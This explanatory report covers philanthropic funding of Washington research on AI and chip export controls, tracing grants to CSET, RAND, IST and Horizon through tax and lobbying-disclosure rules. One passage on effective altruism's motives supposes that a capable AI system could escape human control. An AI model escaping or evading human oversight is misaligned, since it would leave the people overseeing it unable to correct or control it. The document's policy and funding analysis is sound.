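# Philanthropic funding of AI and chip policy research in Washington, and how disclosure rules treat it

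## Chip export controls and the organisations that study them

Nonprofit organisations write much of the research on artificial intelligence, China and computer chips that officials in Washington read, and private donors pay for a good part of it. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give mainly through Good Ventures, their private foundation, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Critics call the grants hidden lobbying, while defenders call them ordinary support for research. Much of the dispute concerns the federal rules on who may buy the chips that train and run AI systems.

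### How the controls work

Export controls on chips are US rules that require a company to get a licence before it sells advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS sets technical thresholds, and a chip that exceeds them needs a licence for the listed destinations. BIS also announces whether it will review applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case by case", meaning the applicant has a real chance of approval. By changing this review policy, BIS can allow or block sales to a country without changing which chips are controlled.

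The bureau also keeps the Entity List, which names companies and institutes that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence. These powers extend well beyond the United States. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for shipping foreign-made sensors and software to the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

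The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and collect comments first, as the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) notes. Outside analysts who want to shape a chip rule must often reach officials before the text is published or comment on a rule already in force.

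Congress can also write controls into law. That takes longer, but a later administration cannot undo a statute by announcing that it will stop enforcing it. Sponsors of chip bills usually try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress passes that defence bill every year.

### Policy since 2022

The present system dates from 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, responded by selling China versions with slower connections between chips, to stay just under the limit. BIS ended this workaround in October 2023. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, the update replaced connection speed with performance density as a test, which is roughly a chip's computing power per unit of area. The update also extended licence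 requirements to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips to China through other countries.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that the rule would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. Chip companies and allied governments objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that it would stifle American innovation and insult dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. It formally repealed the rule eighteen months later.

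Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall below the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the new administration told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, but that summer the administration agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

Some members of Congress wanted stricter controls. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy the most powerful chips before foreign buyers could. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among those who disputed its premise, arguing that American firms were not short of high-end chips. The Senate included the bill in its version of the defence act, but negotiators dropped it from the final text after Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied against it.

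In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. BIS carried this out in January 2026 by moving the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule capped sales of any one product to China at half the volume shipped to American customers. It also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, and the buyer to screen its own customers. The government also charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

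The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, restricted imports. Around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to the Reuters account in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

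By then attention had shifted from buying chips to renting them. A Chinese company could use a processor in a Malaysian data centre over the internet instead of importing one. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, estimated that such arrangements supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power. In November 2026 scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, helped force Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, out of his post for eleven days. BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November, during that episode. In its press release BIS, a Commerce Department office, took the unusual step of crediting the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the text.

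The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo.
- Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on.
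- Factories that make chips for outside designers face stricter checks on whose designs they accept.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, apart from a few provisions.

BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million. This score multiplies the operations a chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told ChinaTalk that the threshold equals about 800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 200 of its best Blackwell chips, while training a leading model takes at least thousands. He welcomed the rule but pointed out a large gap. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese customers could move their rented computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia.

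Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the final defence act. Both chambers still have to pass the act. The AI Overwatch Act, which grew out of Banks's earlier effort, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

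### Why two camps favour the same controls

The official aim of the controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is to restrict China's ability to obtain technology that would modernise its armed forces and threaten the United States and its allies. National security hawks share this view, and many add the economic argument that America should not sell its advantage in computing power to its main rival. In their view, it would be good for the United States to build the most powerful AI systems and bad for China to do so.

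Many of the donors started with a different concern. Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its three big causes are global poverty, the treatment of farm animals and global catastrophes, according to an AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. AI falls under the last. Many people in the movement think that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control or make terrible weapons easy to obtain, and that preventing this deserves a large share of charitable money.

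That fear leads to an interest in chips because the most dangerous AI systems are likely to be the most capable ones, and developers need enormous numbers of specialised processors to build them. Chips are physical objects, and only a handful of companies can design the best ones, manufacture them or build the machines that make them. A government that wants to slow or supervise advanced AI can therefore count chips and withhold them, which it can hardly do with algorithms that spread around the world within hours. The argument for denying chips to China is that it keeps powerful systems away from a state with weaker safeguards and gives the leading American developers more time to be careful. Some people who share the fear oppose the controls because they think they sharpen the rivalry and make an agreement with Beijing on safety harder to reach.

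The two camps disagree about what American companies should do. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) found that some groups with links to effective altruism wanted limits on the development of advanced models, including American ones. A hawk who wants the United States to win a race has little reason to support such limits. But a hawk with no connection to these donors may well make the same recommendation on exports to China as a donor-funded researcher, so the recommendation alone is poor evidence of who influenced whom.

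The case against strict controls also rests on American strength. When BIS moved to allow H200 sales, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that selling the chip under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Chipmakers similarly argue that Chinese developers who build on American hardware stay dependent on it, and that a ban gives their business to Huawei.

### What think tanks do

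A think tank studies public policy and tries to get its findings to the people who make it. Published reports are its most visible product, but much of its effect comes from staff briefing officials and congressional aides in private, testifying at hearings, talking to journalists and answering questions from offices where nobody understands chip manufacturing. A new think tank can make contact with policymakers quickly. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which began work in August 2023, told Matsakis by October that it had met two dozen lawmakers.

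People also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Researchers join the government when a new administration arrives and return to think tanks when it leaves; McGuire's move from the National Security Council to the Council on Foreign Relations is typical. It is much harder to establish how much any report changes a rule. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny was describing his own institution's importance to its staff, but his remark does show what RAND hoped to achieve.

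Five organisations come up repeatedly in the argument over donor money:

- **The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)** is a research centre at Georgetown University. Matheny founded it in 2019, and it studies AI, chips and China, often from Chinese-language sources.
- **RAND** is far older and larger. It began in the 1940s as a research project for the US Air Force and still earns most of its income from government contracts. Matheny became its chief executive in 2022.
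- **The Center for a New American Security (CNAS)** is a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. Two former Pentagon officials founded it in 2007, and its staff often move into senior government posts.
- **The Institute for Security and Technology** is a smaller think tank from the San Francisco Bay Area that works on security problems that new technology creates, among them ransomware, nuclear communications and AI.
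- **The Horizon Institute for Public Service** is not a think tank. It recruits people with technical knowledge and places them as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, in many cases paying their salaries. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that the host office directs each fellow's work.

The circle is small. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes both worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

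### The kinds of tax-exempt body

Under American tax law, a nonprofit organisation's category determines how much it may lobby and what it must disclose about its money.

A **501(c)(3) charity**, named after a paragraph of the tax code, pays no tax on most of its income, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, it may lobby only within limits. RAND, CNAS, the Institute for Security and Technology and Horizon are all 501(c)(3) charities, as is the university that CSET is part of.

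A **private foundation**, such as Good Ventures, is a charity funded by one donor, a family or a few donors. It usually makes grants to other organisations, and it must publish those grants every year. It pays a penalty tax on money it spends on lobbying.

A **501(c)(4) organisation** is an advocacy group that may lobby without limit for its cause. Donors cannot deduct their gifts as charity, and the group does not have to publish their names. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation and supports chip controls, is a 501(c)(4). Some charities set up a sister 501(c)(4) to lobby while the charity does research.

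A **donor-advised fund** is an account at a public charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which organisations should receive grants. The money legally belongs to the charity by then, so public records list the charity as the giver. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages such accounts for many wealthy technology industry donors, has sent millions of dollars to Horizon. The foundation's tax return shows the amount but not which account holder recommended the gift.

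## What grant records show and where the trail stops

No federal register lists gifts to American think tanks. Finding out who paid for a study of chip controls means searching the tax returns that nonprofits must file and the databases and announcements that donors and recipients publish voluntarily. For the Moskovitz and Tuna money, the voluntary records are much more informative. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving both publish lists of grants, and a typical entry gives the date, the amount and a sentence or two on the grant's purpose.

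### The main grants

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended the largest grant, $55 million over five years, to Georgetown University to launch CSET. It explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it expected governments to act on AI more and more often and wanted them to have good advice when they did. It also thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races.

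In the same entry, Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might attract regulation too early, and said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave the centre more money that August. Open Philanthropy also disclosed in the entry that CSET's staff reviewed the text before publication, and that the centre's director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

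Press accounts of Open Philanthropy's 2021 funding for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) range from about $39 million to about $42 million because Open Philanthropy made two grants that August. One was $38.92 million over three years for general support, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The other, which Good Ventures lists under the same month, was $3.33 million for biosecurity, bringing the total to $42.25 million. Press totals often omit a further $8 million for general support, which Good Ventures records in January 2021. In total, CSET received commitments of $105.25 million between 2019 and 2021, all but the biosecurity grant under the donor's AI programme.

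RAND's money came on looser terms. Open Philanthropy called most of it a gift, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, who by then was Matheny. Open Philanthropy reported that he put the $5.5 million from April 2023 into a technology policy training programme and a research fund, and that the $10.5 million from October 2023 also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China.

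Smaller gifts followed in April 2024 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*) and May 2025 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). Open Philanthropy lists a $5 million gift between them, most likely the "July 2024 support" that later entries mention. Matheny allocated another $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*.

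The $10 million grant of September 2025 was different because the donor tied it to a project. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which copies the donor's entry, the grant pays for three years of Canary, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch the centre |
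| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $3.33 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | President's discretion: training programme, research fund |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | President's discretion: the same, plus graduate school and China centre |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | President's discretion: training programme, research fund |
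| RAND | Probably July 2024 | $5 million | President's discretion |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | President's discretion: Technology and Security Policy Center |
| Institute for Security and Technology | March 2025 | $240,597 | Proposals on chip export enforcement |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | President's discretion: training, graduate school, China centre, research fund |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, testing of AI systems |

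The RAND rows total $42 million, including $32 million for Matheny to allocate at his discretion. A tally of AI funding should exclude another $14 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND for biosecurity on the same terms.

Few of these entries mention chips. The one for the Institute for Security and Technology does, and so does Open Philanthropy's *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung — AI Policy Analysis*, which records about $444,000 in March 2022 for a Berlin think tank to report on AI talent and the global microchip supply chain. The entries for CSET and RAND describe institutions or broad programmes. Someone who searched the database for "export controls" would find the small grants but miss the general support that pays for far more researchers. The broad entries also don't show how much of a $38.92 million grant went to work on chips.

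Horizon received $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and another $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, the Washington Examiner reported. It received millions more through donor-advised funds, where the records are much harder to follow.

Other donors give smaller amounts to the same institutions. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which concentrates on risks to humanity's long-term survival. About $1 million of his money went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center in the fund's 2025 round, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* shows that the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an older and more conventional grant-maker, gave CSET $2 million in November 2019 for a programme on AI and cybersecurity.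 That was less than a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy had committed to the centre ten months earlier.

Grants made in 2026 are the hardest to count. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on AI governance closed on 25 January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. Awards from such a call should appear in the donor's database within a few months of being made, but tax returns take much longer. Good Ventures' financial year runs from July to June, so it has until May 2027 to file a return covering a grant made in June 2026, and until May 2028 for one made in July 2026.

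### What the donor and the recipient chose to publish

The grant to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is small, recent and directly about chip controls, so it is convenient to follow through every record.

Good Ventures' entry, *Institute for Security and Technology — AI Chip Export Control Initiative*, gives the month, the exact sum and the grant's purpose, which is to "develop and build support for proposals" on stricter enforcement of the chip rules through research and workshops. It names the two people in charge, Philip Reiner and Steve Kelly. A longer description mentions research into why companies fail to comply and a plan for joint enforcement by several agencies, but it leaves out the phrase about building support. Whether building support for a proposal counts as lobbying depends on definitions in tax law. Still, the phrase shows more clearly than the rest of the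 entry what the donor was paying for, and the donor was not required to publish it.

The entry is less clear about who paid. It says Open Philanthropy "recommended" the grant, the word Open Philanthropy uses for nearly all its grants. Coefficient Giving seldom pays grantees directly. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that the organization usually sends its recommendations to its donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, similar funds at the National Philanthropic Trust, Good Ventures, or the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. The entry appears on Good Ventures' website, which suggests that Good Ventures paid IST, but the text does not confirm it. The payer's identity determines whose tax return should list the grant.

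IST announced the project on 28 May 2025, about two months after the award. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025) names the donor in its headline, and IST's chief executive, Reiner, thanks Open Philanthropy in the text. It describes the goal a little differently, as "actionable recommendations to help decision makers". It omits the amount, so a reader could not judge the scale of the funding from the announcement alone. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* disclosed more about CSET's funding, giving both the donor's name and the $55 million.

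IST could have disclosed less about its funding. Coefficient Giving tells grantees writing up research that they may list it as a funder if their field's norms call for it, and adds, "But if you would rather leave it out, that's fine too." It explains that it wants no special recognition. A policy paper therefore need not name the donor who paid for it unless the think tank's own rules require it.

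The donor's database is also incomplete. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving promises to publish the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, although it sometimes waits for the grantee to announce first. It withholds a grant in rare cases where publication could endanger the grantee, invade its privacy or make its work much less effective, especially in "sensitive political or legal environments". An earlier version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, was more open about the risk to effectiveness, explaining that some grantees work on contentious political issues and that opponents could use information about their work to prepare against them.

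This exception is awkward for policy research in Washington because it could apply to the grants that critics of donor influence most want to see, those on contested political questions. Outsiders cannot tell how often it does. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview of AI safety funders for prospective applicants, was compiled from Coefficient Giving's public grants without knowledge of the total of the non-public ones. The missing grants could be a handful of payments to activists in dangerous countries or something larger.

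The donor also tells the public less about each grant than it once did. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave up its aim of sharing nearly all of its reasoning, which it had inherited from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that advises the public. Since 2023 it has left the names of most individual grantees off its pages, and it has removed some names from older pages. It wrote a short summary page for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025, and the IST grant was made just early enough to have one. No rule requires these pages, and a donor could shut down its grant database at any time.

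### What tax law requires

Every private foundation must file Form 990-PF each year, listing each grant with the recipient's name and address, the purpose and the amount. The form is public and the foundation's officers sign it under penalty of perjury, so it is a useful check on the voluntary database. If Good Ventures paid for a grant and left it off its website, the grant should still appear on the form.

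A foundation has four and a half months after its financial year ends to file its return, and it can request six more. The IST grant of March 2025 fell in the year that ended in June 2025, so the return covering it was due in November 2025, or in May 2026 with the extension. Good Ventures has used the extension before. Its *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 shows $15.5 million in tax paid with its extension request. ProPublica, a news organisation, runs a free database of nonprofit returns. In January 2026, ten months after the award, the newest return on its *Good Ventures Foundation* page still covered the year to June 2024.

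The tax return also carries less detail than the website. Its purpose column is a single box, which the foundation may fill with two words. *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile that the fundraising company Grantable compiled from tax filings, shows that the foundation described its $10.5 million gift to RAND for 2023 as "General Support". That entry omits the China centre, the graduate school and Matheny's discretion over the money, which readers can learn about only because the donor volunteered the information elsewhere.

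The same profile lists $17.89 million going to CSET in 2023, which matches none of the awards of 2019 and 2021, probably because the foundation pays large grants in instalments. In the year to June 2023 it recorded $369 million in grants but paid out $321 million in cash, and at the end of that year it still owed $188 million on grants already promised. Adding the amounts in the donor's database to those in its tax returns would count a good deal of money twice.

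The form also includes questions about politics, such as whether the foundation attempted to influence legislation during the year. Good Ventures answered no for the year to June 2023. That answer covers only what the law defines as influencing legislation, which excludes much of what think tanks do.

IST must also file its own return. Public charities use Form 990, which follows the same timetable, so one that uses the calendar year for its accounts had until November 2026 to report money it received in 2025. The form gives total contributions and grants as a single figure. The charity lists its large contributors for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on an attachment, Schedule B, but the law lets a public charity remove their names and addresses before showing the schedule to anyone else.

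At most, IST's public return could show the amount of the gift without naming the donor. A reader who had already seen the figure of $240,597 on the donor's website might recognise it, but other readers could not tell from the return who gave the money.

Congress in effect required private foundations to disclose both their donors and their grants, but ordinary charities to disclose only their grants. The public is therefore entitled to know who gave Good Ventures, a private foundation, $1.9 billion in the year to June 2023. When a foundation funds a think tank, the clearest official record of the grant is in the foundation's own return, and that record may not exist if the giver is not a private foundation.

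### Where the trail stops

#### Donor-advised funds

Horizon is the best example, because so much of its money came this way. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in gifts to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, based on other organisations' tax returns. About $17.7 million, nearly three-fifths, came from charities that mainly manage donor-advised funds. The largest amounts were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable.

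The legal purpose column is of little use in identifying what these gifts funded. For an organisation that places technology experts in government, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation listed its $6.5 million as "Education" and the National Philanthropic Trust listed its $7.5 million as "Health". By contrast, Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, described its $104,741 gift in a full sentence about moving AI and biotechnology experts into policy roles.

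These returns do not list the adviser who chose Horizon, because the community foundation that holds the account reports the grant as its own. Each return combines a year's gifts to one recipient into a single line, so the $6.5 million may have come from one account or several. The unredacted Schedule B that Horizon sends to the IRS would also list the foundation as the contributor, so the IRS cannot learn the adviser's name from that form.

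Some of the $14 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust was probably given on Coefficient Giving's advice, though the returns do not prove it. Coefficient Giving describes the accounts at both charities as its own, and its predecessor had already given Horizon seed money. But the Silicon Valley Community Foundation made 3,576 grants worth $3.2 billion in 2024, according to Grantable's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*, on behalf of many wealthy people, several of whom have their own interest in AI. Horizon describes its donors as numerous and ideologically varied. Only a matching entry in a donor's voluntary database, or a statement from Horizon, could show whose money it was.

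Although the charity that holds the account formally makes the decision, it nearly always does what the adviser asks. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that it cannot legally guarantee a grant until its outside partners approve it, but that more than 99.5 per cent of the grants it has conditionally approved have gone through, and that most of the exceptions came at the grantee's request. The adviser is therefore the person who matters when assessing influence, but the public record does not identify that person.

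Grantees may choose the less transparent route for reasons other than secrecy. A charity has to show that it draws enough of its support from the public, or the IRS will reclassify it as a private foundation, which faces tighter rules. Coefficient Giving tells American grantees that money from its donor-advised funds counts as public support for this test and that money from Good Ventures does not. A young organisation with one dominant donor therefore has a good legal reason to prefer the donor-advised funds, though the money is harder for readers to trace whatever the motive.

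Good Ventures told the IRS that in the year to June 2023 it made no payment to a donor-advised fund over which it, or people closely connected to it, had advisory privileges. That rules out one route, in which a foundation meets its disclosure duty by reporting a gift to a fund, then directs the money to recipients it does not have to name. The statement does not cover what Moskovitz, Tuna or anyone else may put into such a fund personally, and individuals' tax returns are confidential.

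Donors' and recipients' returns can disagree even when every donor is named. Horizon's returns, as summarised by Grantable, show revenue of $11.9 million in 2022, $4.4 million in 2023 and $13.1 million in 2024. The three-year total of $29.4 million is close to the $30.1 million in the donors' returns, but the figures do not match in any single year. Horizon's 2022 revenue equals, to the dollar, the $11,837,990 that Good Ventures reported for 2023 plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Horizon probably recorded the whole Good Ventures grant when it was promised, while the foundation listed it later, which would be normal accounting on both sides. Because of this mismatch, a journalist who calculates a donor's share of Horizon's 2023 income can get a figure well above 100 per cent.

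#### Advocacy groups

The Action Fund's $100,000 grant became public because a 501(c)(4) organisation must list the grants it makes. Such organisations can keep their donors private, so the records don't show who funded the Action Fund. Since 2020, most have not had to send their donors' names to the IRS either, though they must keep them on file.

How much the public record shows about a donation to an advocacy group, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, depends on who gave it. A private foundation that funds a body other than a public charity must normally take "expenditure responsibility", collecting reports on how the recipient spends the money and passing the details to the IRS. Good Ventures reported such grants in the year to June 2023 and said it had met this duty. An individual's donation to an advocacy group leaves no public record unless the donor or the group discloses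 it.

When a grant to a US charity involves lobbying, Coefficient Giving asks the grantee whether the law will require it to disclose the entity that pays, or the donors behind that entity, and if so when and where. This is a sensible question for anyone who has to comply with lobbying rules, and it also means Coefficient Giving knows which of these names will become public before it makes the grant.

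#### Companies and contracts

A donor can avoid the nonprofit forms by giving through a limited liability company, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Such a company publishes no list of its spending. If it gives to a think tank, the think tank may list the company on Schedule B and then remove its name from the public copy.

Contracts leave a similar but smaller gap. A grant-maker can hire someone to do a particular piece of research, and Open Philanthropy noted that it typically did not publish pages for contracts. That note appears on the page for one exception, a contract worth about $22,400 with a Japanese government-affairs consultancy to study how to build political will for health aid. The contract had nothing to do with chips, but it shows that the donor sometimes hired political consultants.

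Form 990-PF shows only part of this spending. A foundation must name its five highest-paid contractors, and Good Ventures' list for the year to June 2023 includes investment managers and Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to effective altruism. Fees to other contractors are reported only as part of a total, so a policy consultant on a modest fee would not be named. That year, the total for professional services other than law and accounting was $17 million. The foundation classed most of that spending, about $15.8 million on a cash basis, as charitable and only $2.6 million as a cost of its investments.

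#### Regranting

Recipients also make grants. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to the TechCongress Foundation and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. TechCongress and the Association both run fellowships that place technical experts in government offices.

A congressional aide who looked up the funding behind a TechCongress fellow might trace it to Horizon, if TechCongress chose to name it. To identify Horizon's donors, the aide would have to search the donors' own returns one by one, which would lead to Good Ventures and to anonymous accounts at a community foundation. Good Ventures' return lists its grant to Horizon, and Horizon's return lists its grant to TechCongress, but no filing connects the two grants. Because Horizon pools the money it receives,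 even a complete list of its donors could not show whose money went to TechCongress.

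## When advocacy counts as lobbying under US law

Good Ventures told the IRS that it had not tried to influence legislation, using the tax code's narrow definition of that phrase.

Two federal laws define lobbying differently, so a single meeting can count as lobbying under one and not the other. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and organisations that employ their own lobbyists, to register and report. The tax code limits how much a charity may spend on lobbying and penalises a private foundation that spends anything on it.

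### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

#### Contacts and covered officials

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) defines a "lobbying contact" as a spoken, written or electronic message to a covered official on behalf of a client. The message can concern a bill, an agency rule, an executive order, the running of a federal programme or a nomination that needs Senate approval. A think tank whose employees lobby on its behalf counts as its own client.

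In Congress, almost everyone a researcher would want to meet is a covered official. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate, includes in this category members, their staff, committee staff and anyone else "functioning in the capacity of an employee". That phrase should cover a fellow who works in a senator's office but is paid by an outside group such as Horizon.

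The executive branch list is much shorter. It consists of the president and vice-president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, officials in the government's top five pay levels, generals and admirals, and a class of political appointees known as Schedule C. At BIS, it includes the under secretary and the assistant secretaries. It does not include the career civil servants who draft chip rules and review licence applications, or most of their career managers, so a researcher can repeatedly press them for a new rule without making a lobbying contact.

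The act also exempts several kinds of message, even to a covered official. Four of them matter for think tanks:

- testimony to a congressional committee, or written material for the record of a hearing;
- speeches, articles and other publications that are available to the public;
- written comments in a public proceeding, and replies to a Federal Register notice that go to the official named in it;
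- written information that a covered official has asked for, if the request was for something specific.

The third exception is less useful for chip rules than for most other rules, because BIS does not have to ask for comments before it acts. A private approach to the under secretary about a rule BIS is still drafting is a lobbying contact.

#### Who has to register

A person counts as a lobbyist only if they are paid for the work, make more than one lobbying contact for the client, and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on "lobbying activities" over any three-month period. These activities include the contacts themselves and any preparation, planning or research that the person intended, when doing it, for use in contacts. Time spent on a message that falls under one of the exceptions also counts towards the 20 per cent if the message was meant to support a contact.

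For a full-time employee, 20 per cent of a quarter is about 13 working days. Someone who spends ten days of the quarter preparing for and attending meetings with senators is not a lobbyist, however influential the meetings are. The test applies to each person separately, so an organisation whose twenty researchers each spent nine days a quarter on lobbying activities, 180 days in total, would have nothing to register.

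A person must meet both parts of the definition to count as a lobbyist. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate give the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for a client. One contacts officials but spends only 15 per cent of her time on lobbying, while the other spends 25 per cent but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

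An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register only if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 of income from a client. These figures took effect in January 2025 and are adjusted for inflation every four years. Registration is due within 45 days.

Enforcement depends heavily on organisations deciding for themselves whether they must register. The Clerk and the Secretary issue guidance but cannot make binding rulings, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the act. GAO, Congress's audit office, checks compliance each year by sampling the reports that lobbyists have filed, as its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* describes. Because the sample includes only filed reports, it cannot identify a think tank that should have registered but did not.

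#### What a registrant discloses

Registrants file reports every quarter. One *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed that January by Anthony Cimino for an organisation in San Francisco, lists the GAIN AI Act and BIS's AI Diffusion Rule among its subjects. It names five in-house lobbyists and the bodies they approached: the House, the Senate, the White House and the Commerce Department. It also discloses that one of the lobbyists was previously an aide to a Washington state congressman.

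The January report names a specific bill, a specific rule and the offices contacted, a combination no grant database offers. But registrants round their spending to the nearest $10,000 and do not identify the individual officials they met. They also need not state which side they took, so a reader cannot tell whether the lobbyists wanted the GAIN AI Act to pass.

#### When a funder must be named

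A registrant must name any outside organisation that both pays more than $5,000 towards its lobbying in a quarter and "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate count a funder as active if it helps to choose the lobbyists, set legislative priorities or design strategy, or takes a leading role in forming a coalition. They count it as passive if it only donates, receives reports on legislation, or occasionally answers technical questions or comments informally on strategy.

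A foundation could therefore give a registered group $10 million and read its progress reports without being named on the form. Even an active funder can usually be left off if the client's public website lists it as a contributor and the form includes the web address. This exception doesn't apply if the funder plans or controls a substantial part of the lobbying, which the guidance generally puts at 20 per cent. The rule is stricter for foreign entities, which must be named if they finance a substantial part of the client's activities, even if they have no say in the lobbying.

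These disclosure rules have no effect if the group that receives the money is not registered to lobby, because it then files no lobbying report in which to name anyone.

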